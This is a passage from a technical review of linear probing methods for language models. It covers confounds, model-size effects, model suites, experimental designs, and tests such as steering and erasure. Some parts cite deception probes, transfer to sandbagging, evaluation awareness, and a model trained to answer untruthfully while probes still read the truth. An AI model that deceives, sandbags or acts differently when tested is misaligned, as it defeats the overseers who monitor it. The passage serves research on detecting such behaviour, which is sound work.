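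The instructions around an example can affect a probe's performance more than the probe's design does. In a comparison of about 2,000 deception probes, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes 70.6% of the variation in performance to the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. This is a larger share than training data, layer or token averaging accounts for.

### Language proficiency across corpora

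The deception datasets differ in many ways at once, and the models come from only two families. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) compared size and transfer more systematically in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*. They took 6,049 essays by language learners from nine corpora in seven languages and trained probes to predict each writer's proficiency, from beginner to advanced. The probes used activations from seven embedding models, which turn a text into a vector for uses such as search.

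The score, quadratic weighted kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large errors more than small ones. In one test, the held-out essays came from the same nine corpora as the training essays, and in the other, they came from a corpus left out of training entirely. These are the best-layer scores for the three Qwen3 embedding models, which differ mainly in size.

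| Probe | Tested on | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | same corpora | 0.660 | 0.703 | 0.728 |
| Logistic regression | new corpus | 0.407 | 0.497 | 0.447 |
| Linear regression | same corpora | 0.682 | 0.672 | 0.677 |
| Linear regression | new corpus | 0.451 | 0.404 | 0.377 |
| Average of five probe types | same corpora | 0.684 | 0.705 | 0.712 |
| Average of five probe types | new corpus | 0.427 | 0.452 | 0.453 |

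Larger models did better on average when probes were tested on the same corpora they were trained on. On new corpora, the ranking of the models depended on the probe and the layer, and linear regression got steadily worse as model size increased. The highest score on new corpora among the seven models was 0.520, from linear regression on E5-Large, a 0.6B model. For comparison, a classifier using only essay length, sentence length and word length scored 0.446 on the same corpora and 0.336 on new ones.

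The researchers conclude that the probes learned features of each corpus that correlate with proficiency, such as its language, topic and type of task. A larger model may encode these features more clearly too, which would raise the score only on data where they still predict the label.

Some of the drop probably has other causes. Raters assigned levels differently across corpora, and one corpus took them from the course each learner attended. Kappa also depends on the spread of levels, and 775 of the 806 Italian essays fall into two neighbouring levels. Linear regression may also be less accurate because the 8B model's activations have 4,096 entries and there were about 4,800 training essays. In Njaradi and colleagues' theory, error peaks when these two numbers are close, unless a penalty keeps the weights small.

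### Word cues and minimal pairs

Words can reveal the label even when the layout doesn't. If the harmful requests in a dataset mention weapons and the harmless ones mention recipes, a probe only has to learn a broad difference in topic. Topic is usually easy to read from activations, so a few examples are enough. This is probably why Wu and Wei got a high AUROC with 32 labels on several of the public safety datasets they tried.

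A text-only baseline measures how well the words alone predict the concept. It is usually a linear classifier on word counts, with less weight for words that occur in many texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both this baseline and always guessing the more common class. A probe's margin over the text-only baseline can be much smaller than its raw score suggests. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), a probe was 90% accurate at identifying which of six types of thinking a question requires, compared with 73% for the word-count classifier and 16.7% for chance.

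Probes can still read more than words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether probes could identify the capabilities a query requires, using 220 queries with misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were 79% accurate, compared with about 62% for three text-only baselines. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that a word-count classifier did significantly worse than a probe on datasets neither had trained on.

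Comparing a probe with a word-count classifier is fair only if both are trained on the same labeled examples. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), the word-count classifier for toxic messages had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labels, only about 38 of them toxic, and 0.904 with about 5,100. Even with the same labels, a probe trained on few examples could beat the word-count classifier and still be reading individual words. A word-count classifier can't use "strangle" unless the word occurs in its training examples, whereas a language model may already give "strangle" and "choke" similar vectors. A stricter baseline would average the model's initial token vectors, before any layer has processed them.

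Minimal pairs are meant to remove word cues from the data. In Wu and Wei's truth dataset, the false answer for one subject is the true answer for another, so "United States Marine Corps" isn't a sign of falsehood by itself. Their jailbreak pairs put the harmful and harmless request inside the same wrapper, so a probe can't use the wrapper to tell them apart.

The harm pairs needed more work because Claude kept using certain words on one side. While Claude wrote, a program updated a list of these words every minute. Once a word had appeared only in the harmful request in 30 more pairs than only in the harmless one, or the reverse, the program listed it for use on the other side in later pairs. For example, both requests in one pair use "never". The harmful one asks how to hold a worker to a debt she can never pay off, and the harmless one asks how to help her out of it.

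The balancing was incomplete. When the writing ended, pairs with "never" only in the harmful version outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless version by 13,896. Further edits cut this gap to 7,377, or 1.4% of roughly 523,000 pairs. A classifier that used only this word would have an AUROC of about 0.507, but one that combined many small cues could score higher.

Two relations in the truth test set also kept a spelling cue. Wu and Wei dropped facts in which the subject and the answer share a word, but this filter missed "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi", which is easy to tell from the false version with "Angelo" by spelling alone. The cue is weaker in the other relation, which states that one thing is a subclass of another. A text-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.61 on that relation, compared with 0.85 on given names. Baselines based on whole words may miss such cues.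 *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tried four text-only baselines, and the best used sequences of three to five characters.

Matching the rest of the text also doesn't help if the words that determine the label are themselves a shallow cue. In some of the 16 pairs in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the test version explicitly mentions a benchmark or a test. A probe trained on these pairs might detect such mentions but miss subtler signs of a test.

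### When layout and size work together

Larger models may encode both layout and the concept more clearly, so either could explain why a probe's score rises with model size. The table extends the calculation from the start of this section to two hypothetical larger models. Each gap is the distance between class means, in standard deviations of the noise.

| Model | Layout gap | Concept gap | AUROC with the confound | AUROC with one layout | AUROC with layouts swapped |
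|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Large, clearer layout | 4 | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| Large, clearer concept | 2 | 3.5 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

When layout is confounded with the concept, probes on the two large models get the same score, and both results seem to show that the concept becomes easier to read as model size increases. The scores differ when all the test examples share a single layout.

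Real results can match the pattern in the table's second row. In the deception tests on held-out role-playing dialogues, AUROC rose from 0.863 for the 1B Llama model to 0.908 for the 3B model and 0.936 for the 8B model. Transfer to sandbagging didn't improve with model size, and was worst at 8B.

Format may also have affected the disputed size trend for evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports that GPT-OSS-20B scored much higher with its default chat template (the markers that separate the turns of a conversation) than with two alternatives. Model families use different templates, so comparing sizes across families also changes the format. Manek compared sizes within families, but computed each probe's direction from activations at an answer letter and then averaged its scores over the whole prompt. The sandbagging experiment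 shows that the choice of tokens can matter a lot.

Wu and Wei's minimal pairs are the best evidence that increasing model size helps probes read more than layout. The two examples in each pair share a layout, so a probe can't use it to tell them apart, yet probe error still fell as model size increased in every task and model family. The truth dataset is especially informative because no language model wrote its sentences, so a writing habit like Claude's use of "never" can't explain the trend there.

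## Experimental designs that separate the factors in small and mid-sized models

Minimal pairs rule out layout as the reason probes do better on larger models, but they can't show that size is the reason, because developers change other things along with size. Google trained Gemma 2 2B and 9B to imitate a larger model's predictions, a method called distillation, but trained the 27B model on text in the ordinary way. It also trained the three models on different amounts of text (2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens, respectively). The steady fall in AUROC that Manek found across these models could come from size, distillation or the amount of training text.

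Pooling several model families adds more differences. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *DataDecide* that off-the-shelf models vary in data, optimiser and design all at once. In the spelling study by Acharya and colleagues, the smallest and largest of the 16 models are both post-trained, while ten of the others are base models. The researchers also estimated the size trend within each family, which removes differences between families but not differences within a family, such as those in Gemma 2.

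### What model suites hold fixed

A model suite is a set of models trained under matched conditions. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a suite with eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All learned from the same 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English text collection, in the same order and with the same batch size. Each model has 154 checkpoints, so researchers can compare two sizes at a point where both have processed the same text. They can also reconstruct every batch and count how often a fact had occurred by that point.

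Pythia models of different sizes still differ in width, depth, the number of attention heads (parallel units inside an attention block) and the learning rate (which scales each training update). Some pairs differ in fewer of these than others.

| Pair | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| 410M and 1.4B | 24 layers, 16 heads | width (1,024 and 2,048), learning rate |
| 2.8B and 6.9B | 32 layers, 32 heads | width (2,560 and 4,096), learning rate |
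| 1.0B and 1.4B | width 2,048 | layers (16 and 24), heads (8 and 16), learning rate |
| 410M and 1.0B | learning rate | width, layers, heads |

In the last pair, Ravulapalli and Chadha's probes for name–task pairings performed near the baseline on the 410M model and well above it on the 1.0B model. The learning rate can't explain the jump, but head size might, as well as width, because each attention head handles 64 numbers in the 410M model and 256 in the 1.0B model.

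Pythia also includes a second version of each model size, trained on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. Comparing the two versions shows the effect of repeated documents, but not of exposure to one chosen concept. Exposure counts may be wrong for the 2.8B model. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) excluded it because its checkpoints might not match the published data order.

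The original suite has only one training run per size on each version of the data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each new run has a different random seed, which changes both the starting weights and the batches, so the spread between runs reflects their combined effect. Two of the ten 410M runs had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. A study that used only one 410M run could pick one of these and might mistake its low accuracy for an effect of size.

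Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes on seven language tasks. Scores rose with model size, but by a second measure the benefit depended on the task. This measure was the probe's code length divided by its code length on an untrained copy of the model. For tasks about meaning, such as sentiment, the ratio was 5 to 10 percentage points lower in models above 100 million parameters than in smaller ones, but it hardly differed for grammatical tasks, such as parts of speech. The effect of model size on one concept may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on another.

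DataDecide (Magnusson et al.) varies the data as well as the model size, with models trained on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds each. Every model gets 100 training tokens per parameter, so the 4M model trains on 400 million tokens and the 1B model on 100 billion. On the same corpus, a fact would occur about 250 times as often in the larger model's training. Size trends in DataDecide therefore combine the effects of more parameters and more training text. Pythia instead trains every model on the same number of tokens, about 4,300 per parameter for the 70M model and 25 for the 12B model, so its size trends show what happens when parameters increase and the text stays the same.

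Checkpoints can only partly fix this mismatch. A 1B model that is a tenth of the way through its run has processed 10 billion tokens, the same number as a 100M model at the end of its run. But developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the 1B checkpoint hasn't reached that stage. Also, the released checkpoints for the 750M models stop at about 41% of the token budget, according to *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026).

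DataDecide gives an idea of how often model size changes which of two training corpora is better. In about 80% of comparisons, the corpus that produced the better 150M model also produced the better 1B model. The models were compared on question-answering benchmarks, and probe error might behave differently.

The OLMo models, whose data and checkpoints are also open, reach larger sizes, but OLMo-3 has only two.

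### When to train models from scratch

Researchers using these suites can't choose how often a particular fact occurs in the training data, so they can only look for correlations with exposure, as Merullo and colleagues did.

Biderman and colleagues tested a change in training data that takes fairly little compute. Starting from a Pythia checkpoint, they repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced gender bias on a targeted benchmark. Researchers could add or remove facts in the same way. But most of the training stays the same, so this might have little effect on a concept that the model learned early.

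Training from scratch gives full control over model size and training data, and small models need little enough compute to make it practical. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about four hours on a processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second.

### A crossed design

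A crossed design tests every combination of the factors. Here is a hypothetical one for size, training length, exposure, format and probe labels.

1. Invent 30,000 people and give each a birthplace. Assign them at random to three groups of 10,000, whose birthplaces will occur 10, 100 or 1,000 times in the training text, in varied wordings. At 20 tokens per sentence, this comes to 222 million tokens.
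2. Mix these sentences into ordinary text to make one corpus of 5 billion tokens and another of 20 billion. Each fact occurs equally often in both.
3. Train six sizes, doubling from 15 to 480 million parameters, on each corpus with three seeds. For each seed, use the same data order at every size and make a new random assignment of people to groups. This makes 36 models and takes about 12 days on the same processor.
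4. Write a true and a false statement about each person, swapping birthplaces within a group so that no town signals the answer. Put every statement in two layouts, a bare sentence and a question with a proposed answer.
5. Set aside a fifth of the people for testing. For every model, group and layout, train probes on 32 to 16,000 labels.

It makes sense to train one of the largest models first. If its probe's accuracy stays at chance even for facts that occur 1,000 times in the training data, the study needs an easier concept.

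Only size and training length require new models. Exposure, layout and labels vary within each model, so differences between training runs have little effect on comparisons of these factors.

| Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Size | error at different sizes, with the same corpus, facts, layout and labels |
| Training length | error after 5 and 20 billion tokens at one size, with equal exposure |
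| Exposure | error on the three groups of facts within one model |
| Format | error on the same statements in the two layouts |
| Probe labels | error on the same test statements as labels increase |
| Size × exposure | whether going from 10 to 1,000 occurrences helps more at some sizes |
| Size × format | whether the difference between layouts changes with size |
| Size × labels | whether the half-way point changes with size |

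The first five rows are main effects, which average over the other factors. The last three are interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Biderman and colleagues found an interaction of three factors in Pythia. How often the terms in a question occurred in the training data began to correlate with accuracy after about 65,000 training steps, but only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. In smaller models, the correlation was largely absent throughout. (This was the accuracy of the models' answers, not of probes.)

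Estimating an interaction takes more training runs than estimating a main effect with the same precision. Suppose probe error varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a study uses two model sizes, two training lengths and three seeds per combination. The standard error is about 0.012 for the main effect of size, but 0.023 for the interaction, which is the difference between the two sizes' gains from longer training. Reducing the interaction's standard error to 0.012 would take about four times as many runs. A larger test set wouldn't help, because it would only give more exact measurements of the same few models.

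When a factor varies within each model, researchers can calculate its effect in each model and then test whether that effect changes with model size. Acharya and colleagues did this with probes for a word's last letter. They subtracted probe accuracy at the word from accuracy at the end of the question, and the difference rose by 0.091 for each tenfold increase in parameters (p = 0.017).

### The same results on different scales

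Whether model size and training interact can depend on how researchers measure error. In a hypothetical example, longer training lowers the probe error of both a small and a large model.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Error after short training | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Error after long training | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Fall in error | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Fall in the natural log of error | 0.69 | 0.92 |
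| Fall in log-odds of error | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Gain in the gap between classes (standard deviations) | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Longer training reduces raw error more in the small model but log error more in the large model, because it removes 60% of the large model's error and only 50% of the small model's. The last two rows show almost no interaction between model size and training length. One uses the log of error / (1 − error), and the other uses the distance between class means that would give each error if scores were normally distributed.

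The effect measured in raw error will almost inevitably be smaller in the large model here, because that model's error would have to fall to zero to match the small model's drop of 0.20.

In real data, the apparent effect of model size can depend on how the results are measured. Between the first checkpoint and the end of stage 1, the error on truth fell by 0.135 in OLMo-3 7B and by 0.074 in the 32B model, but the proportional falls were nearly equal. Acharya and colleagues found that the gap between probe accuracy and the model's own accuracy on last letters shrank with model size, with a correlation of −0.81. Probes on the largest models were already 99 to 100% accurate, which left little room for a wide gap. In log-odds, the correlation was −0.31 and not statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance to rely on log-odds, so they dropped the claim that the gap shrank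 with size.

Raw error is the right scale for a team that wants to know how many more pairs a probe will rank correctly, and log error is the right scale for testing a power law. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results, and publish the error for every combination so that others can recalculate the interaction on a different scale. Changing the scale can't remove an interaction if one factor's effect reverses direction as the other factor changes. In PolyPythias, accuracy on some benchmarks fell between about 10,000 and 100,000 training steps at every size except 410M. If the 410M model improved over the same period, the effect of training would differ between sizes on any scale.

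### Choosing the layer and the token

Picking the layer with the best test score favours deep models, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose every layer is equally good and the scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of 24 layers would score about 0.039 too high on average, and the best of 80 about 0.049. In practice the inflation should be smaller, because neighbouring layers tend to have similar errors.

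Acharya and colleagues probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model. An earlier version of the study had probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more layers to choose from. They divided the words into three parts and chose the layer for each part by its accuracy on the other two. Choosing the layer by its test score instead would have raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task, and this increase did not tend to be larger in deeper models.

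Experiments should probe layers at the same relative depths in every model. In Wu and Wei's test, the best layer for truth was the 16th of 24 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and the 64th of 80 in the 72B model. Probing layer 16 in both would read the larger model only a fifth of the way through, well before its best layer.

The choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) studied two models that wrote out their reasoning while moving through a grid. They used linear probes to predict which of four directions a model would choose if it had to answer at a given point in its reasoning. To select tokens without labels, they estimated which words each activation made more likely and ranked the activations by the total probability of direction words.

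| Model | Highest-ranked tokens | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.800 | 0.655 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.503 | 0.347 |

Each probe was trained and tested on the same kind of token, and guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25. At every layer, probes were more accurate on the highest-ranked tokens than on random ones, by 0.12 to 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B and by up to 0.25 in the Qwen model. By contrast, accuracy in GPT-OSS-20B barely changed between layers 11 and 20. Probes still did better on higher-ranked tokens after the researchers removed direction words and the two tokens on either side of each.

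The table can't show an effect of size, because each model wrote its own reasoning. To compare sizes, researchers should give every model the same text and read the same token.

Even then, the result depends on how the probe combines tokens. Wu and Wei compared using the last token with using a weighted combination of the last 64. With 100 labels, the last token led by 0.028 on the 1.5B model and 0.065 on the 32B model. With 10,000 labels, the combination led by 0.046 on the 1.5B model and 0.025 on the 32B model. The improvement from 1.5B to 32B therefore looks larger with the last token, by 0.037 at 100 labels and 0.021 at 10,000. Researchers who use only one method could mistake part of this difference for an effect of model size.

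Software errors can also cause the wrong token to be read. Gemma 2's software adds blank tokens to the left of short prompts, but Acharya and colleagues' early code was written for blank tokens on the right, so it read the wrong position. It scored Gemma-2-9B's own answers about first letters as 9.8% correct, although the model got 100% right in ordinary generation. Printing the selected token for a few examples from each model would catch such mistakes.

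### Matching width, wording and knowledge

To test whether a wider model's advantage comes from giving the probe more numbers to read, researchers can project all activations to a common dimension, such as 512, before training the probe. A random projection does this by multiplying each activation by a fixed random matrix. If the wider model still has an advantage, the number of probe weights can't be the cause, because it is now the same for every model.

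An advantage that disappears after projection is harder to interpret, because the projection removes more information from the wider model. Suppose two classes are 2 standard deviations apart in an activation of 4,096 numbers with equal noise in every direction. A random projection to 1,024 numbers roughly halves the gap, which raises the best possible error from 0.08 to 0.24. Keeping the directions of greatest variance instead can entirely discard a concept that accounts for little of the variance. It is best to also report results at full width and results from untrained models of each width.

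The wording also has to be identical across models, including the words before the ones being probed. Acharya and colleagues found that starting a sentence with "In the word" instead of "The word" raised probe accuracy for last letters by 0.04 to 0.05, even though the probed word's tokens were the same. A difference of that size could hide a modest effect of model size or be mistaken for one. Models in one suite usually share a tokeniser, so they also split the text into the same tokens.

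Researchers should also train probes on different numbers of labeled examples, increasing the number until the error stops falling. If they measure error at only one number, they can't tell whether a probe does better because its error levels off at a lower value or because it learns from fewer examples.

A larger model may also do better just because it knows more facts. To find out whether it represents known facts more clearly, researchers can limit the test to facts that every model knows. Wu and Wei's filter for the sycophancy dataset does this only partly, because they applied it only to the smallest model.

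It is better to check each model directly, for example by testing whether it gives the true statement a higher probability than the false one in several wordings. A model that guesses would pass one comparison half the time, but five in a row only 3% of the time if the guesses were independent. The guesses probably aren't independent, since a model that associates a name with a country will favour the same town in every wording.

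The set of shared facts can also become small and unrepresentative. If six models each got a random half of the facts right, all six would get only 1.6% of them right. Real overlap should be larger because some facts are easy for every model, but the shared set would then consist mostly of easy facts. In PolyPythias, even models of the same size trained with different seeds agreed only moderately in their answers on two science benchmarks (kappa of about 0.5).

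Researchers should report results both for all facts and for the shared facts alone. Larger models have lower probe error partly because they learn more facts, so a test on only the shared facts misses part of the effect of size.

### Fitting parameters and tokens separately

Training a model at every combination of size and training length takes a lot of compute, but a fitted formula can separate the two factors using fewer models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Guide Labs did this for models that it trains to be interpretable. The company labels the training text with more than 33,000 concepts and inserts a module that has to detect them before the output layer. The module splits the activation into the labelled concepts, other concepts that the model learns without labels, and a remainder.

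The team trained models with budgets that spanned a thousandfold range of compute. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so at a fixed budget a model with twice the parameters trains on half the tokens. Using several budgets lets researchers estimate the two effects separately. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) fits each measure m to the number of parameters P and training tokens D:

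m(P, D) = e ± (A₁·P^(−α) + A₂·D^(−β))

Here e is the value that the measure approaches as both increase, A₁ and A₂ set the size of each effect, and α and β set how quickly the effects fade. The sign is plus for measures where lower is better and minus for the others.

| Measure | Responds most to |
|---|---|
| How accurately the module detects labelled concepts | parameters |
| How well it separates labelled concepts from the others | parameters |
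| How well the words each concept promotes match its human label | tokens |

The formula explained 62 to 94% of the variation in the measures, compared with 49 to 75% for a formula that used only total compute. Its two extra constants make a close fit easier, but the gain suggests that models with equal compute differ depending on how developers divided that compute between parameters and tokens.

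These results may not apply to probes on ordinary models. A probe leaves the model unchanged, whereas Guide Labs trains the whole model to make the concepts easier to detect. Its training text also comes with concept labels, so D counts both the text the model learns from and the labels the detector learns from, which are separate factors for an ordinary model.

The formula adds the effects of parameters and tokens, so it assumes that extra data changes a measure by the same amount at every model size and can't reveal an interaction on the measure's scale. The measure of separation divides by the square of the hidden width. If the overall variance of the concept vectors doesn't grow with width, this measure would improve in wider models even if they separated concepts no better.

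### How many sizes a study needs

Comparing two model sizes can show that the larger model has lower probe error, but not whether the error falls gradually or drops suddenly. In Wu and Wei's results for Qwen2.5, about four sizes over a tenfold range were enough to estimate a reasonably stable slope, assuming the trend is a power law.

Testing that assumption requires more model sizes. Under a power law, error keeps falling on both sides of a suspected step, whereas under a pure step it stays flat on each side. With Wu and Wei's slope for truth, 0.22, error should fall by 14% each time model size doubles, which is a drop of 0.028 from an error of 0.20. With three seeds per size and the earlier standard deviation of 0.02, this drop is only 1.7 times the standard error of the difference. With three sizes on one side, each double the last, error should fall by 26% from the first to the third,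 or 0.053, which is 3.2 times the standard error. Six sizes, three on each side, are therefore a rough minimum. A shallower slope would require a wider range of sizes or more seeds.

Researchers also need to test model sizes close to the suspected jump in accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested two Pythia sizes below the jump and three above it. Testing the remaining sizes would show whether accuracy is flat on either side, but Pythia has no model between 410M and 1.0B. Researchers would have to train one or two models in that range to find out how abrupt the jump is.

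The choice of score can also make gradual improvement look sudden. Magnusson and colleagues note that accuracy can jump with model size while the probability of the right answer improves more smoothly, because an answer counts as correct only once it is more probable than every alternative. The binding task has 25 possible answers, so its probes could show the same effect. Reporting the average log probability that the probe assigns to the right answer would show whether it improved steadily before accuracy jumped.

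## What a positive or a null result says about the model

On the name–task prompts, linear probes work for Pythia models with at least 1 billion parameters and barely work at 410 million. These scores alone are not enough to conclude that the larger models use the probed information to answer, or that the smaller model lacks it.

The argument from a success goes like this:

1. A linear probe predicts the concept from the model's activations on held-out examples.
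2. The probe reads the concept itself, not something correlated with it.
3. The later layers rely on the same information.
4. Therefore the model uses the concept to produce its output.

The argument from a failure is shorter:

1. A linear probe on a small model scores close to chance.
2. If the model had the concept, this probe would have scored higher.
3. Therefore the model lacks the concept.

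Untrained networks, control tasks and minimal pairs help check that a probe reads the concept itself. They don't show whether later layers use that concept, or whether a failed probe could have succeeded.

### Correct probes and wrong answers

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested probes on 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt listed eight name–task pairs. They scored the probes only on test prompts that the model answered wrongly, where guessing among the eight tasks would be right 12.5% of the time. The probes were right 32% of the time on average across the 14 models with enough errors to measure, and 65% of the time in OPT-1.3B.

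A probe might do this by picking the most recent task in the list. To rule that out, the team kept the list fixed and changed only the name in the question. The probes followed the change more often than chance in all of the 16 models except Pythia-410M.

It looks as if these models had the right answer and lost it on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha explain why this doesn't follow. Let Z be the correct task, R the activation just before the output matrix, S the model's scores for the candidate tasks, and Ẑ the task with the highest score. The model computes S from R and Ẑ from S, and no computation can add information about Z. This is the data-processing inequality:

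H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

H(Z | R) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains after an ideal decoder reads the activation R. The information about Z lost between the activation and the scores S is H(Z | S) − H(Z | R). Comparing a probe with the model's answer doesn't measure this loss, because the comparison leaves out S.

In their counterexample, Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and R equals Z. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. Answer 0 always scores higher, so the model always chooses it and is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe on R gets all of these cases right, but so would a classifier that read only the scores, because Z can be calculated from the score for answer 1. The concept also affects the output, since the right answer's score rises from −2 to −1 when Z is 1, but this is never enough to change the model's choice.

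A fairer test is to train one classifier on the activation and another on the scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this at two checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, with six pairs per prompt and 25 candidate tasks. They tested both classifiers on a prompt template left out of training. The table covers only prompts that the model answered wrongly.

| Training step | Errors | Accuracy from activation | Accuracy from scores | Log loss from scores minus log loss from activation |
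|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 232 | 4.7% | 2.6% | −1.81 |
| 143,000 | 193 | 14.0% | 18.1% | −0.01 (−0.18 to 0.16) |

A positive number in the last column would mean that the activation was the better source. The late comparison shows no such advantage, but it was a weak test because neither classifier clearly beat the 16.7% accuracy expected from guessing among the six listed tasks. The early result can't mean that the scores contain more information than the activation, because an ideal decoder could always do at least as well with the activation. The classifier on the activation probably overfitted, since it had 2,048 inputs and only about 20 training examples per task.

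Probes did much better under easier conditions. On another set of 400 prompts at the final checkpoint, a probe on a selected layer identified the correct task for 225 of the 272 prompts the model got wrong. In 78 of those 225 cases, the model gave the correct task a probability of at least 1/6, so some of the errors were near misses.

The model's output probabilities can also help detect its errors. Ravulapalli and colleagues built an error detector from disagreement between the probe and the model. Its AUROC was 0.079 higher than that of the model's confidence. It was only 0.025 higher than that of the entropy of the output probabilities (how spread out they are), a difference that could be due to chance.

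### Steering towards an answer

Steering tests whether later layers respond to a direction. For each error, Ravulapalli and Chadha added a vector to the activation and then ran the remaining layers. The vector pointed from the model's answer towards a target answer and was half as long as the activation. The target was either the correct answer (the "oracle") or the probe's answer. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length.

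| Model | Training step | Errors | Repaired, oracle | Repaired, probe | Repaired, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| 6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| 6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| 6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

By the end of training, the oracle vector repaired nearly 90% of errors in both models, and the random vector repaired about 8%. The direction of the change therefore matters, not just its size. But a model can respond to a large change along a direction that it doesn't normally rely on.

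When the probe predicts the correct answer, the oracle and probe vectors are identical. The difference in repairs between them at step 8,000 therefore comes entirely from model errors where the probe was also wrong. In the 1.4B model, the later layers could already respond to the right vector at that step, so better targets from the probe may explain much of the later improvement. In the 6.9B model, oracle repairs also rose a lot after step 8,000, so its later layers may have become more responsive as well.

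Repair counts don't include the correct answers that steering makes wrong. At step 8,000, steering towards the probe's answer lowered the 1.4B model's accuracy over all prompts from 25.5% to 23.8%. At the final checkpoint, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

A failed steering test is as hard to interpret as a failed probe. In *Legible Failures*, steering DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B towards the correct answer repaired only 18% of its errors, possibly because the steered layer was a poor place to intervene. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model trained with rewards until it never answered truthfully in a context involving a "rival". A probe could still read the truth perfectly, yet small pushes along the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials. The rate of truthful answers was already zero before the pushes, so the test could have detected only an increase.

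### Erasing a concept

Erasure tests whether the model needs the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this until no new probe could beat always guessing the most common class. For a direction w of length 1, removal replaces h with

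h − (w·h)w

which makes the probe's weighted sum zero for every example. They then measured how well BERT's output layer could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
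| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Before any erasure, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy. Probes detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Erasing part-of-speech information lowered prediction accuracy far more than the random control did, which is good evidence that the output layer uses it. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker because erasing them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing any 738 dimensions would leave very little information.

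Even the result for phrases is limited, because Elazar and colleagues altered the activations after the last layer, and earlier layers may already have used phrase boundaries. Erasure can also remove other properties that correlate with the target. To check, they gave the erased labels back as extra inputs and retrained the output step. Word accuracy recovered to 92.7% for the 45 parts of speech but only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had removed more than intended.

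Newer methods remove far fewer directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) uses two, mean projection and LEACE, that don't require training a series of probes. For a concept with two classes, removing the difference between the class means is enough to prevent logistic regression from learning the concept. But non-linear information about the concept can remain, and later layers might use it.

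Steering and erasure can lead to different conclusions about the same direction. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction reliably changed the language a model wrote in, but removing it didn't completely erase the language. The direction was enough to change the output, but it wasn't the model's only representation of the language.

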